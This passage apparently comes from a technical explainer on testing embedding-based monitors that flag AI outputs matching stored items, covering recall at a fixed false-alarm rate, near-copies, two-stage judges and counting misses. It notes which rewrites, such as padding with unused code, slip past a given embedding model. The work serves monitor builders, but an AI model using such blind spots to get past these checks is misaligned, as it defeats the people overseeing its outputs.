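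Developers have also used embeddings to search training data for copies of test questions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes raising the similarity threshold to 0.8 to reduce false matches, then having a language model check some of the closest pairs. It reports that recall stayed high, but checking close pairs can't show how many real matches the threshold excluded. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) mentions recall problems in a small pilot of embedding search.

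### How to test a monitor

A useful test has to measure recall at a false positive rate that the owner can afford. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Choose stored items whose functions played no part in training the detector or setting its threshold.
2. Rewrite them in ways that the detector's developers didn't train on, including new algorithms and translations into other languages. Run tests to confirm that each rewrite still works.
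3. Make near-copies that do something different, and confirm the difference with tests.
4. Collect a large sample of ordinary outputs from the AI model, and set the threshold so that the monitor flags only 0.01% of the non-matches.
5. At that threshold, measure the recall for each kind of rewrite and the share of near-copies that the monitor flags.
6. Check the false positive rate on a new sample of outputs.

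The sample in the fourth step has to be large. In a sample of 100,000 outputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% allows only ten false alarms, and chance could easily make that five or 18. If one output in 10,000 is a real match, the sample will also contain about ten real matches, so someone has to check the highest-scoring outputs by hand. Otherwise, real matches will count as false alarms and push the threshold too high.

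The false alarm rate for near-copies should be reported separately because even a small share of near-copies can produce more false alarms than there are real matches. If 1,000 of the million daily outputs are near-copies and the monitor flags 90% of them, that adds 900 false alarms a day. Precision then falls from 44% to 7.4%, even if the false alarm rate on all other outputs is 0.01%.

The owner should repeat the test for each embedding model they are considering. Voyage-Code-3 and Jina-Code-1.5B did equally well when Sun and colleagues searched for solutions in another language. But with a threshold of 0.85, a monitor using Voyage-Code-3 would catch the average rewrite that adds a lot of unused code, while one using Jina-Code-1.5B would miss it.

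In a two-stage system, the judge's test should use pairs that the embedding search has flagged. The recall that matters is the share of all rewrites that both stages flag.

Once the monitor is running, its misses are hard to count. In the daily stream, only 20 of the roughly 990,000 outputs that raise no alarm are rewrites, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 random ones to find a single miss. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes misses easier to find, but the reviewer can still overlook rewrites with very low scores. The owner can also insert known rewrites into the stream and count how many raise an alarm. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of rewrite inserted.
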